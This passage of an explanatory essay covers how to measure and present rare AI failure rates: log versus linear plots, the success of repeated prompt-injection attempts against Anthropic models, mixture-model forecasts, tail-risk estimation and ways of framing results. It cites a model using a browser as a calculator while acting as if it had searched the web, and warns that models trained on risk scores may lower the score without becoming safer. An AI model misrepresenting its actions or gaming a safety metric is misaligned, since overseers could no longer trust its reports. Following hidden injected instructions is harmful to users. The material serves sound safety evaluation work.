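Linear axes also hide large differences between low failure rates. On a plot 10 centimetres tall that runs from 0 to 33%, a rate of 1% is three millimetres above the bottom. A rate of 0.01% is 0.03 millimetres above it, less than the thickness of the line. Both look close to zero, although the first rate is 100 times the second.

Most people find linear axes easier to read. Menge, MacPherson and colleagues (2018), in *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation*, surveyed members of the Ecological Society of America. On their overall measure, 93% interpreted plots correctly when both axes were linear, and 56% did when both were logarithmic. An earlier summary of the survey, *Log(arithms) are confusing, but we consume them like a band of beavers* (2017), reports a larger gap when respondents were asked whether a change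 was speeding up, steady or slowing down, a question that matters for failure curves. With linear scales, 91% answered correctly, compared with 30% with logarithmic ones. Menge's *Eschew logarithmic obfuscation!* reports that the ecologists' confidence did not predict their understanding, and that a referee of the survey paper misread its logarithmic axes.

Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed about 2,000 US adults a curve of total deaths and asked in which of two weeks deaths had risen more. Their regression results imply that 84% of those who saw a linear scale answered correctly, compared with 41% of those who saw a logarithmic one. The gap was smaller for forecasts of the next week's total, which were accurate for 41% of the linear group and 30% of the logarithmic group.

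These questions mostly suit linear axes because they are about differences, such as how many more people died. But *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* found that a logarithmic scale helped people anticipate exponential growth. A reader of a failure curve may need both the difference between two rates, which shows how many failures a change prevents, and their ratio, which shows how the curve is falling.

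### How to draw a failure curve

Testers can therefore plot the same results in two panels, side by side. One panel has two logarithmic axes, for judging the shape of the curve. The other has two linear axes and covers only the amounts of the resource that the developer might pay for. Using several panels has some experimental support. *Lost in Magnitudes* (2024) compared ways of charting very large ranges and found that people estimated ratios more accurately from charts divided into panels than from a single logarithmic scale.

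The tick marks on a logarithmic axis should show real values, such as 10%, 1% and 0.1%. Calling Bullshit, a website about misleading uses of data, advises against labelling the axis with the logarithms themselves, since a reader who misses the word "log" will badly misjudge the scale. If possible, the resource axis should also show how many dollars or seconds one trial takes, with the date of the prices.

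On the logarithmic panel, a result with no failures should appear as an arrow pointing down from the upper bound, with the count beside it. For the extra level in the example, the arrow starts at 3% and is labeled "0 of 100". The reader can then see that the failure rate at that level might be higher than at the level before it. A fitted curve should be solid up to the last tested level and dashed beyond it. If curves with and without a floor fit about equally well, the plot should include both dashed lines so that the reader can see where they separate.

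The caption can give the factor by which the resource must increase to halve the failure rate. This factor should come from the highest levels tested, because an average over the whole curve would be too optimistic. In the invented results, the average factor is 5.5, but the step from 256 to 1,024 units implies about 11. The caption should also give an interval for the factor. With 10,000 trials at each of those two levels, the 95% interval is roughly 5 to 70. With only 1,000 trials at each, the interval would include the possibility that the failure rate had stopped falling.

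## What happens to the failure rate when an attacker can try again?

With 64,000 tokens of thinking, the email company's assistant obeyed 1.2% of the hidden instructions in its test. That is the risk from an attacker who sends only one email. If an attacker sends a hundred, and each has an independent 1.2% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 70%.

A single-attempt rate can also exaggerate how much a safeguard helps. Anthropic let an automated attacker make 200 attempts against Fable 5.1 in each of 40 coding scenarios. The results include requests that an older model answered in its place. Filters that look for hidden instructions cut the share of successful attempts from 57% to 13%, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the filters.

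The number of attempts an attacker gets depends partly on the defender. Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive, because real attackers rarely get to practise on the exact system they want to attack, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. If a company closes an account after five suspicious requests, the attacker gets about five attempts per account.

### When every case is equally hard

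Suppose that every test case has the same chance p of giving way at each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The attacker then fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so success within k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Results for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025 and has since replaced, show where this formula fails. The security company Gray Swan attacked the model with prompts from a public competition, choosing ones that had worked against several models. The table compares the success rates in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* with those the formula predicts from the first rate.

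| Attempts | Formula with p = 4.7% | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula's prediction is slightly too high at ten attempts and far too high at a hundred, when more than a third of the cases had still not failed. The gap was even wider in a test with an attacker that refined its attacks as it went. In coding tasks without extended thinking, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 0.7% for one attempt and 17.5% within 200, compared with the 75% that the formula predicts for 200.

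The likely explanation is that some cases are much harder to break than others. If each attempt had a 7.5% chance of success on 63% of Gray Swan's cases and no chance on the other 37%, the average success rate would be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred, very close to the reported figures. The attacker would break most of the vulnerable cases early and waste later attempts on the rest.

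For a given average p, differences between cases can only lower the rate of success within k attempts, so the formula gives the highest possible rate as long as the attempts at each case are independent. The actual rate can be much lower. Anthropic ran 61 malicious coding requests ten times each on Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. The model refused in 90.3% of the runs and did not refuse in the other 59. Anthropic published only the average, so those 59 runs could have come from as few as six requests or as many as 59. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in ten attempts was therefore between 10% and 97%.

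### Five successes against Fable 5.1

Gray Swan's newer benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, again from public competitions. Anthropic reports these success rates for its own models:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another developer, reached 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most other developers' models were between 24% and 53%. The attacks differ from those used on Opus 4.5, so comparing the two sets of results does not measure progress between the models. Fable 5.1 was the newest Fable model until November 2026, when Anthropic released its successor, described in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

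The figures for Fable 5.1 are based on five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, a rate of 0.07%. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 0.02% to 0.16%. It would be wider if several successes came from the same scenario.

With p at 0.07%, the formula for identical cases gives 0.7% within ten attempts and 1.0% within 15, which matches the reported figures. This match doesn't show that the scenarios are equally hard. If only four of the 37 scenarios were vulnerable, and attacks succeeded on 0.65% of attempts in each, the overall success rates within ten and 15 attempts would again be 0.7% and 1.0%. Success within k attempts is roughly k times the average success rate per attempt, however the risk is spread, as long as even the weakest cases are unlikely to fail within k attempts.

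The two versions give clearly different results only when the attacker tries many more times. The chance of at least one success within 1,000 attempts of the same kind would be about 50% if all 37 scenarios were equally vulnerable and 11% if only four were vulnerable.

### Giving each case its own p

A mixture model replaces the single p with a distribution of p across cases. The share of cases still unbroken after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k over that distribution. Researchers often choose the Beta distribution, which has two constants, α and β. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1)·(1 − p)^(β−1), and its average is α/(α + β).

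The Beta is popular because the average has a closed formula. The share still unbroken after k attempts is a product of k fractions:

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

Each fraction is the chance that a case which has held so far will hold once more. With α = 1 and β = 19, the first attempt succeeds in 5% of cases. Among cases that have held for 100 attempts, the next attempt succeeds in 1 in 120, or 0.8%. The rate falls because the easier cases have already been broken and dropped out, not because any case has become harder to break.

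The table shows success within k attempts for three distributions with the same average of 5%.

| Attempts | All cases at 5% | Beta, α = 1, β = 19 | Beta, α = 0.2, β = 3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| 100 | 99% | 84% | 49% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 98% | 68% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 99.8% | 80% |

The long-run difference comes from the cases with p near zero. After k attempts, the attacker has probably broken nearly all the cases with p well above 1/k, so most of the remaining cases have a p of about 1/k or less. In a Beta distribution, the share of cases with such a small p is roughly proportional to (1/k)^α, so the unbroken share falls as a power law in k with exponent α. When α is below 1, cases cluster near p = 0 and the unbroken share falls slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues derived a power law from an average of exponential curves in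 the same way.

### Forecasting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Making 1,000 attempts at every case is expensive, so Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used the Beta distribution to forecast the result from fewer. They made 100 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests and found the α and β that best explained how often each request succeeded. The forecast then starts from S, the measured success within n attempts, and extends it to N attempts:

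1 − (1 − S)·(n/N)^α

If an attacker has broken 60% of the cases within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the unbroken share is forecast to shrink by a factor of 10^0.3, or about 2, by the thousandth attempt. It would fall from 40% to about 20%, so about 80% of the cases would be broken.

Feng and colleagues checked the method on twelve combinations of attack method, model and grader, using two small models from 2024 and 2025. Its forecasts for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 points for a simpler method that treats each request's observed success rate as its true p. The simpler method's forecasts were nearly always too low, because it gives a request with no successes in 100 attempts a p of zero and so forecasts no successes for it, however many attempts follow.

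The experiments also show that a test with one attempt can rank attacks wrongly. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

The formula can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to break 95% of the cases. Forecasts based on 200 attempts per request were 466, 382 and 197 for three combinations, while the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These estimates are useful for deciding when to block an account.

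An average error of 1.66 percentage points is small when the question is whether an attacker will break 75% of the cases or 90%. It may be large relative to the share of cases that remain unbroken. In one combination, the true success rate within 1,000 attempts was 99.97% and the forecast was 99.71%. The error was 0.26 points, but the forecast share of unbroken cases, 0.29%, was about ten times the true share of 0.03%.

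The Beta distribution also doesn't fit every dataset. When fitted to the first two figures for Opus 4.5, 4.7% and 33.6%, it predicts about 85% within 100 attempts, well above the reported 63%. This test is harder than the one Feng and colleagues used, because it extrapolates from only ten attempts. Researchers dispute the shape of the curve. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that the exponent drifts as attempts increase because p follows a roughly log-normal distribution instead of a Beta.

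### What n attempts per case can determine

Singh and Singh (2026) proved in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that testers can't, in general, determine from their data which of these distributions is the true one, however many cases they test.

In one population of test cases, each attempt has a 50% chance of success on every case. In another, attempts always succeed on half the cases and never on the rest. One attempt per case gives a 50% success rate in both populations, so even a million cases would not distinguish them. With two attempts per case, the attacker breaks 75% of the cases in the first population but still only 50% in the second.

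More attempts per case rule out this particular pair, but other pairs remain. Take a population in which p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and another in which half the cases have a p of 21.13% and half have 78.87%. If testers make three attempts at each case, they will find no successes in a quarter of the cases, one in a quarter, two in a quarter and three in a quarter. This is true of both populations. The share of unbroken cases then develops as follows:

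| Attempts | p spread evenly | Two values of p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 4.7% |
| 30 | 3.2% | 0.04% |
| 100 | 1.0% | practically 0 |

After k attempts, the share of cases still unbroken in the first population is 1/(k + 1), which approaches a power law as k grows. In the second population the share falls exponentially, because every case has a p of at least 21%. Singh and Singh built the same kind of pair for 64 attempts per case. Their two populations give identical counts up to the 64th attempt, so testing more cases with 64 attempts each would not distinguish them.

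The proof depends on moments. The first moment of a distribution of p is the average of p, the second is the average of p², and so on. If testers make n attempts per case, the share of cases with exactly c successes is the average of:

(number of ways to place c successes among n attempts) × p^c·(1 − p)^(n−c)

This expands to a polynomial in p whose highest power is p^n, so its average depends only on the first n moments. There are n + 1 of these polynomials, one for each count from 0 to n, and adding multiples of them gives every polynomial up to that power. Knowing the share of cases at every count is therefore equivalent to knowing the first n moments.

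The unbroken share after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k, which involves the first k moments. For three attempts, it is:

1 − 3·(average of p) + 3·(average of p²) − (average of p³)

Testers who made three attempts per case know all of these averages. Testers who made only two don't know the last one, because many distributions have the same first two moments but different third moments. With n attempts per case, testers can therefore determine the chance of success within k attempts when k is at most n, but generally not when k is larger.

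Testing more cases makes the estimates of the first n moments more precise, while making more attempts per case adds new moments. Singh and Singh also constructed pairs that give the same counts but have different long-run exponents, so a fitted α is an assumption about the cases near zero that the counts support only indirectly.

The theorem assumes that attempts at the same case are independent and that testers draw cases at random from a larger population. If the list of cases is fixed, each case has its own p, which testers could in principle learn, but only by making many more attempts at that case.

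### How wide is the range?

Singh and Singh tested whether all the distributions that fit the counts give similar forecasts, because the theorem would matter little in practice if they did. They used public data on Llama 3 models that had made 10,000 attempts at each of 127 to 140 maths or programming problems. A problem the model has not yet solved corresponds to a case the attacker has not yet broken.

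They imagined an evaluator who makes only 16 attempts per problem but has an unlimited supply of similar problems, and so knows exactly what share remains unsolved after each number of attempts up to 16. They then calculated the lowest and highest unsolved shares after 1,000 attempts that would be consistent with those shares.

| Problems and model | Unsolved after 16 | Range after 1,000, from 16 attempts | Range after 1,000, from 64 attempts |
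|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths, 8 billion parameters | 33% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| Competition maths, 70 billion | 19% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| School maths, 70 billion | 0.8% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| Programming, 70 billion | 84% | 50% to 78% | 71% |

The top of the range is 1.5 times the bottom for the programming problems and about 2,600 times for competition maths with the larger model. An evaluator could report that the larger model will leave 1 maths problem in 13 unsolved, or 1 in 35,000, and either claim would fit the results.

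Going from 16 to 64 attempts per problem narrowed all four ranges to almost nothing, but the calculation ignores chance variation in which problems the evaluator draws. Singh and Singh also give a cruder interval that allows for this, based only on the share of problems with no successes. With 128 competition problems and 16 attempts at each, the typical interval for the smaller model ran from almost zero to 42%.

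Occasionally, only one distribution of p fits the counts. If testers make two attempts per case and the average of p² equals the square of the average of p, then every case has the same p, and the formula for identical cases is right for any k. With more attempts per case, the counts can also determine the distribution when p takes only a few separate values. Real data will almost never meet these conditions exactly, but they can come close. The larger model solved one of the school maths problems in only 13 of 10,000 attempts and each of the others in more than 20%. Because that gap is so large, forecasts that fit the counts from 64 attempts per problem can barely differ.

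A fitted Beta distribution can be badly wrong even then. It predicted that 0.001% of the school maths problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, but the actual share was about 200 times higher. For the two competition maths sets, it overestimated the number of unsolved problems by 33% and 43%. The success of Feng and colleagues' forecasts is good evidence for their method on similar attacks, but that evidence comes from checking the forecasts against 1,000 real attempts, and the 100 attempts used for fitting could not have provided it alone.

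### Cases that nobody has broken

An attack curve can flatten even when every remaining case can eventually be broken. The curve for Opus 4.5 flattens as if 37% of the cases were permanently safe. Suppose instead that each attempt on one of those cases has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. They would then add less than half a percentage point to the attacker's success rate within 100 attempts, which is too little to notice. Within 10,000 attempts, the attacker would break about 86% of all the cases, and within 100,000, practically all of them.

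By the rule of three, a single case that has not failed in 100 independent attempts could still have a per-attempt failure rate of up to 3%. If the rate is 3%, there is a 95% chance of at least one failure in another 100 attempts.

The larger Llama model failed to solve 87 of the 140 programming problems in 10,000 attempts at each. If those problems are impossible for it, 71.3% of the set will remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. If the evaluator assigns each one a success rate of about 1 in 20,000 per attempt, a common statistical adjustment for a count of zero, the figure is 67.8%. Singh and Singh report both figures and treat the choice between them as a convention, because failing 10,000 times does not prove that a problem is impossible for the model.

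The opposite claim, that an attacker with enough patience will break everything, has the same weakness. A Beta distribution puts no cases at a failure rate of exactly zero, so its forecast tends to 100% as attempts increase, whatever the data. If some cases are unbreakable, the fitted curve won't account for them.

Evidence that a case can never be broken has to come from something other than failed attempts. For example, if the email assistant has no way to send files, it can't forward one, no matter how many emails the attacker writes. Without such evidence, the company can report only how many cases held for a given number of attempts.

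### Getting it right every time

Repeated tries also matter when nobody is attacking, because someone who uses an assistant for the same job every day needs it to succeed every time. If the chance of failure on a task is f, the chance of k successes in a row is (1 − f)^k. This is the same expression as before, so the share of tasks that a system gets right k times in a row also depends on how the failures are spread across tasks.

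In addition to malicious requests, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a set of 61 sensitive but permitted coding requests, such as analysing the results of a security test. It ran each one ten times, and the model helped in 98.4% of the runs, which means it failed to help in ten of the 610. If those failures came from ten different requests, the model helped every time on 51 of the 61 requests, or 84%. If they all came from one request, it helped every time on 60, or 98%.

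The two patterns call for different remedies. If the failures are scattered, a user who gets a refusal can try again and will probably succeed. Retrying is useless if one request always fails, but everyone else can rely on the system. Anthropic could distinguish the two patterns by publishing how many requests succeeded in all ten runs.

Singh and Singh's result applies here too, because ten runs per request determine consistency over at most ten tries. If someone runs the same request on 250 working days a year, a 98.4% success rate gives them a 1.6% chance of a year without failures, assuming every request is equally reliable. If instead one request in 61 always fails and the others never do, 98% of users will have a year without failures.

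## How much does a small failure rate matter across millions of uses?

A failure rate describes one use of a system, but a company with millions of customers also needs to know how many failures to expect in total. Suppose further work lowers the email assistant's failure rate to 0.01%, or one email in 10,000. An office that handles a few hundred emails a week may never notice a failure, while a large email provider will have failures every day.

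### From a rate to a count

If the failure rate is p and people use the system N times, the expected number of failures is p × N. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as for an attacker's repeated attempts.

At a rate of 0.01%, this gives:

| Uses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 100 | practically 100% |
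| 1 billion | 100,000 | practically 100% |

The chance of at least one failure is nearly equal to the expected number of failures when that number is far below one, but falls below it as the number grows. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that receives a million queries a day and answers one in a million harmfully. The paper treats the daily chance of a harmful answer as equal to the expected count, which is one. The chance is actually 63%, so more than a third of days would pass without a harmful answer.

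The formula for the chance of at least one failure is valid only if failures are independent, but the expected count holds either way. Suppose the assistant has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that makes it fail on 1% of emails, and otherwise never fails. The expected count over a million emails is still 100, but there is a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of about 10,000. A test of 2,000 emails would almost certainly expose such a flaw if it were already active, but not if the flaw only matters once somebody invents a new kind of attack. That attack could then work on every copy of the assistant at once.

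### Why "it will certainly happen" says little

If uses are independent, any failure rate above zero makes at least one failure almost certain at a large enough scale. At a failure rate of p, the chance of at least one failure passes 99% after about 4.6/p uses, which is 46,000 uses at a rate of 0.01% and 4.6 billion at one in a billion. Over a billion uses, a system that fails once in 10,000 uses and one that fails once in 100 million are both almost certain to fail at least once, but the first will fail about 100,000 times and the second about ten.

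If a single failure would be a catastrophe, the warning may be all a decision-maker needs. Otherwise, the decision depends on how much harm the failures cause. *agent-risk* (2026), which presents a method for assessing changes to AI agents, lists insurers, certifiers and courts among the institutions that need a stated loss, with its evidence and uncertainty.

Suppose the assistant fails 100 times per million emails. Ninety of those failures leak something trivial and cost $10 each, nine leak business documents and cost $1,000 each, and one leaks a client's medical history and costs $100,000. The total loss is $109,900, or about 11 cents per email, and the medical leak accounts for 91% of it. A safeguard that prevented all the trivial leaks would cut the failure rate by 90% but the loss by less than 1%.

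The loss also depends on whether anyone notices the failure. If the company spots a wrongly forwarded file within minutes, it may be able to withdraw access before anyone opens it, but a leak that nobody notices can continue for months.

The company also has to compare the assistant with whatever would replace it. If employees reading the same emails would fall for 300 hidden or fraudulent instructions per million, the assistant prevents 200 failures. If the alternative is a simpler program that can't forward files, the assistant adds 100.

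### Predicting the rate before release

The estimated number of failures is only as accurate as the failure rate used to calculate it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI estimates failure rates from real conversations. OpenAI takes conversations with an earlier model, removes everything after a user's message, and has the new model write the next response. An AI grader then counts the failures. After release, OpenAI runs the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compares the two rates.

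Over three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For GPT-5.4, though, they were no more accurate overall than assuming every rate had stayed the same since the previous model. The simulation did better than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The least accurate prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments. A rate of 352 per million would be disastrous if each case leaked medical records, but calculator hacking does less harm because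 the user may still get a correct answer.

The simulation can't measure failures that are much rarer. A failure that occurs in one in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

### Forecasting failures that the test is too small to contain

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to forecast such failures from a much smaller test. They start with a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour in question. This measures the query's risk of causing a failure even if every sampled response was safe, whereas a single response only shows whether the model failed that time.

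They forecast three measures of risk for n queries:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries with an elicitation probability above a threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each query once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

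s = −ln(−ln p)

A higher probability gives a higher score. One in a million becomes −2.63, 1% becomes −1.53 and 50% becomes 0.37.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the largest values from many different distributions behave in one of only three ways. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel type. In the tail, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above s is then approximately a straight line:

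ln(share above s) = a·s + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the highest score among n queries, they set the share to 1/n and solve for s:

s = −(ln n + b)/a

The formula p = e^(−e^(−s)) converts this score back into a probability. Suppose the line gives a highest elicitation probability of one in a million for 100 queries and one in 10,000 for 1,000 queries. The score then rises by about 0.41 with every tenfold increase in queries.

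| Queries | Highest score | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 6.5% |

If the whole distribution follows this line, the average failure rate is about 1.3 in a million. A test that samples one response to each of 1,000 queries has only about a 0.1% chance of showing a failure. Over a million uses, the chance of at least one failure is about 74%, even though the worst query typically fails only 6.5% of the time. Jones and colleagues also found in their data that aggregate risk could be high without any single query being very dangerous.

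### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small samples of these queries to test Claude models from 2024 and larger samples to simulate deploying them. To save computing power, they mostly calculated the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence instead of judging sampled responses.

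They compared their method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

| Measure | Straight-line fit | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

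Of the misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all test sizes, 72% of the forecasts of worst-query risk were that close. The straight-line method underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a model too early.

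An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. If that figure and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must be wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The average absolute error was below two percentage points because most of the probabilities were so small. But over a billion uses, confusing a failure rate of one in a billion with one in a million changes the expected number of failures from one to 1,000.

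In a smaller experiment that came closer to real use, the researchers sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that signalled useful instructions. In three quarters of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

### What the forecast assumes

The forecast's most important assumption is that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when this is false. A developer can come close to meeting this assumption by testing on past queries or running a small trial release. However, attackers change their queries in response to the model, and users find new tasks for more capable models. The forecast also assumes that the tail continues along the fitted line and that ten scores are enough to locate that line.

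*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, counting a response as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The method's forecast of the highest elicitation probability was too low for all eleven open models tested.

A test can miss the most dangerous prompts even if it draws from the right distribution. In one experiment, an especially effective kind of prompt made up 0.32% of the total. A random sample of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a sample of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the smaller sample contains none, a line fitted to it describes only the less dangerous prompts, and a better fitting method would not help.

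Schwarzer and Niekum also proved that two distributions can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ greatly in their tails. If two in a million deployment queries are a new and dangerous kind, the typical query hardly changes, but a million queries have an 86% chance of including at least one of them.

Developers can allow for this shift in queries if they can put an upper bound on how much more common dangerous queries will be in deployment than in the test. If such queries will be at most ten times as common, the developer can use the forecast for ten times as many uses. In the invented example, a company expecting 100,000 uses would plan for a worst-query risk of 6.5% instead of 1.7%. This margin doesn't cover other errors in the forecast.

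They propose training the model until its tail follows the line. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about three on toxic prompts kept out of training. They warn that a model trained on a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, so developers should also check the model with measurements not used in training.

### Newer estimates of tail risk

Several 2026 papers estimate very low probabilities without extrapolating from a line, but they measure different things. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability that a single query elicits a harmful response. They use importance sampling, as Kim and colleagues did on maths problems. They oversample harmful responses rather than difficult inputs, drawing the responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. For five small open models, their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary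 responses and took 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison can't confirm estimates far below one in 10,000, and the method requires access to the model's parameters.

Researchers had a separate model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For some requests, rewording changed the estimated probability of a harmful response by several powers of ten. For one request to Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, the estimate was 5 in a trillion for the original wording and 1.5 in a thousand for the most dangerous rewording. A developer who tested only the original would expect practically no failures in a million uses, but if everyone used the most dangerous rewording, there would be about 1,500.

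Estimates from 30% of the reworded requests also predicted the worst case among the other 70% well. The random split appears to have put versions of the same request in both groups, so this is weak evidence about requests the test never included.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a failure, such as an extremely long response, exceeds a chosen severity. The method reaches rare failures in stages. If 10% of prompts produce responses that pass a first length threshold, 10% of those pass a second, 10% of those a third and 20% of those the last, the overall probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02%. Some of the estimates needed only 200 responses, and the method works on models that outsiders can only prompt, such as GPT-5.4.

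The prompts come from random combinations of tokens, which are unlikely to resemble what people type. Eshra and colleagues therefore call their results "controlled reference measures" rather than estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. A developer can use the results to compare models, but multiplying them by the number of real uses would not give a meaningful count of how many times the behaviour occurs.

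Researchers also have to decide how to score these estimates. For a true probability q and an estimate p, one common penalty is:

ln(p/q) + q/p − 1

One scoring rule gives a tenfold overestimate of the failure rate a penalty of 1.4 and a tenfold underestimate a penalty of 6.7. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, which makes it impossible to rank methods that sometimes return zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) introduced a penalty that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

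The researchers tested this on small models whose true probabilities, between one in a billion and one in 100,000, were known from over four billion runs. When overestimates and underestimates were treated as about equally bad, the researchers' own estimation method scored best on two of three models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates were treated as much worse, an older method scored best because it tended to overestimate. The best method for a catastrophic risk may therefore be a poor choice for deciding which of many minor faults to fix first.

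### How long until the first failure?

In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) measure risk by how many responses a model gives to a prompt before the first unsafe one. If responses are independent and each is unsafe with probability p, the first unsafe response comes after 1/p responses on average. When p is 0.01%, the average is 10,000 responses, but there is a 50% chance of an unsafe response within about 6,900 and a 10% chance of one within about 1,050.

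Testers often stop before they see any failure, so they know only that the first one would have come later. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while most patients are still alive. Davidov and colleagues use methods from these trials. They train a model to predict the time to failure from the prompt, then use separate prompts to adjust the predictions so that they serve as lower bounds. At a 90% setting, about nine in ten new prompts should produce no unsafe response before their bound.

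This guarantee holds even when responses to the same prompt depend on each other, but new prompts must come from the same distribution as the ones used for the adjustment. It is also an average over prompts, so the one in ten that fail early could include all the most dangerous ones.

Developers can often fix failures they have already seen, so they may care more about when a new kind will appear. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper bound on the chance that the next use shows a kind of failure not yet seen. Testers can check the bound after every trial and stop once it is low enough, without making it less reliable. In a simulation based on real coding-agent sessions, with failures sorted into 538 kinds, the bound fell below 10% after 3,045 sessions on average. At that point, almost one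 in ten further sessions could still show a new kind of failure.

### Five ways to state the same result

Suppose the email company handles 100,000 emails a day, and a new filter cuts its failure rate from 0.05% to 0.01%. The most effective hidden instruction it knows of still works 40% of the time. The company could describe the result in any of these ways:

| Framing | Result | Decision it serves |
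|---|---|---|
| Relative reduction | 80% fewer failures | Which of two filters to use |
| Absolute reduction | 0.04 percentage points | Whether the filter is worth its cost |
| Failures per million | 500 before, 100 after | How many incidents to prepare for |
| Average time to first failure | 29 minutes before, 2.4 hours after | How soon monitoring must be ready |
| Worst case | 40% before and after | Whether to add a second safeguard |

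The relative reduction makes it easy to compare filters because the number of emails cancels out. But it would also be 80% if the rate had fallen from 50% to 10%, which would leave a very unsafe product. A relative change can also exaggerate danger, since a rise from one to two failures in ten million uses doubles the rate but adds only one failure.

The absolute reduction can be used to calculate the cost of preventing each failure. If the filter costs a tenth of a cent per email, the company pays $1,000 per million emails and prevents 400 failures, or $2.50 for each. Over a billion emails, a reduction of 0.04 percentage points prevents 400,000 failures, even though it looks trivial. Readers are likely to overestimate the importance of a change when a test contains only difficult cases. A rise of five percentage points in the failure rate on such a test sounds serious even if users almost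 never enter cases like these.

Failures per million make small rates easier to compare. Kim and colleagues point out how much accuracies of 99.9% and 99.999% differ at scale, with 1,000 failures per million for the first and ten for the second. But a million can be the wrong scale. The filtered assistant's rate of 100 failures per million emails sounds too alarming for an office with 20,000 emails a year, which should expect two failures a year, and too reassuring for a provider with a billion emails, which should expect 100,000.

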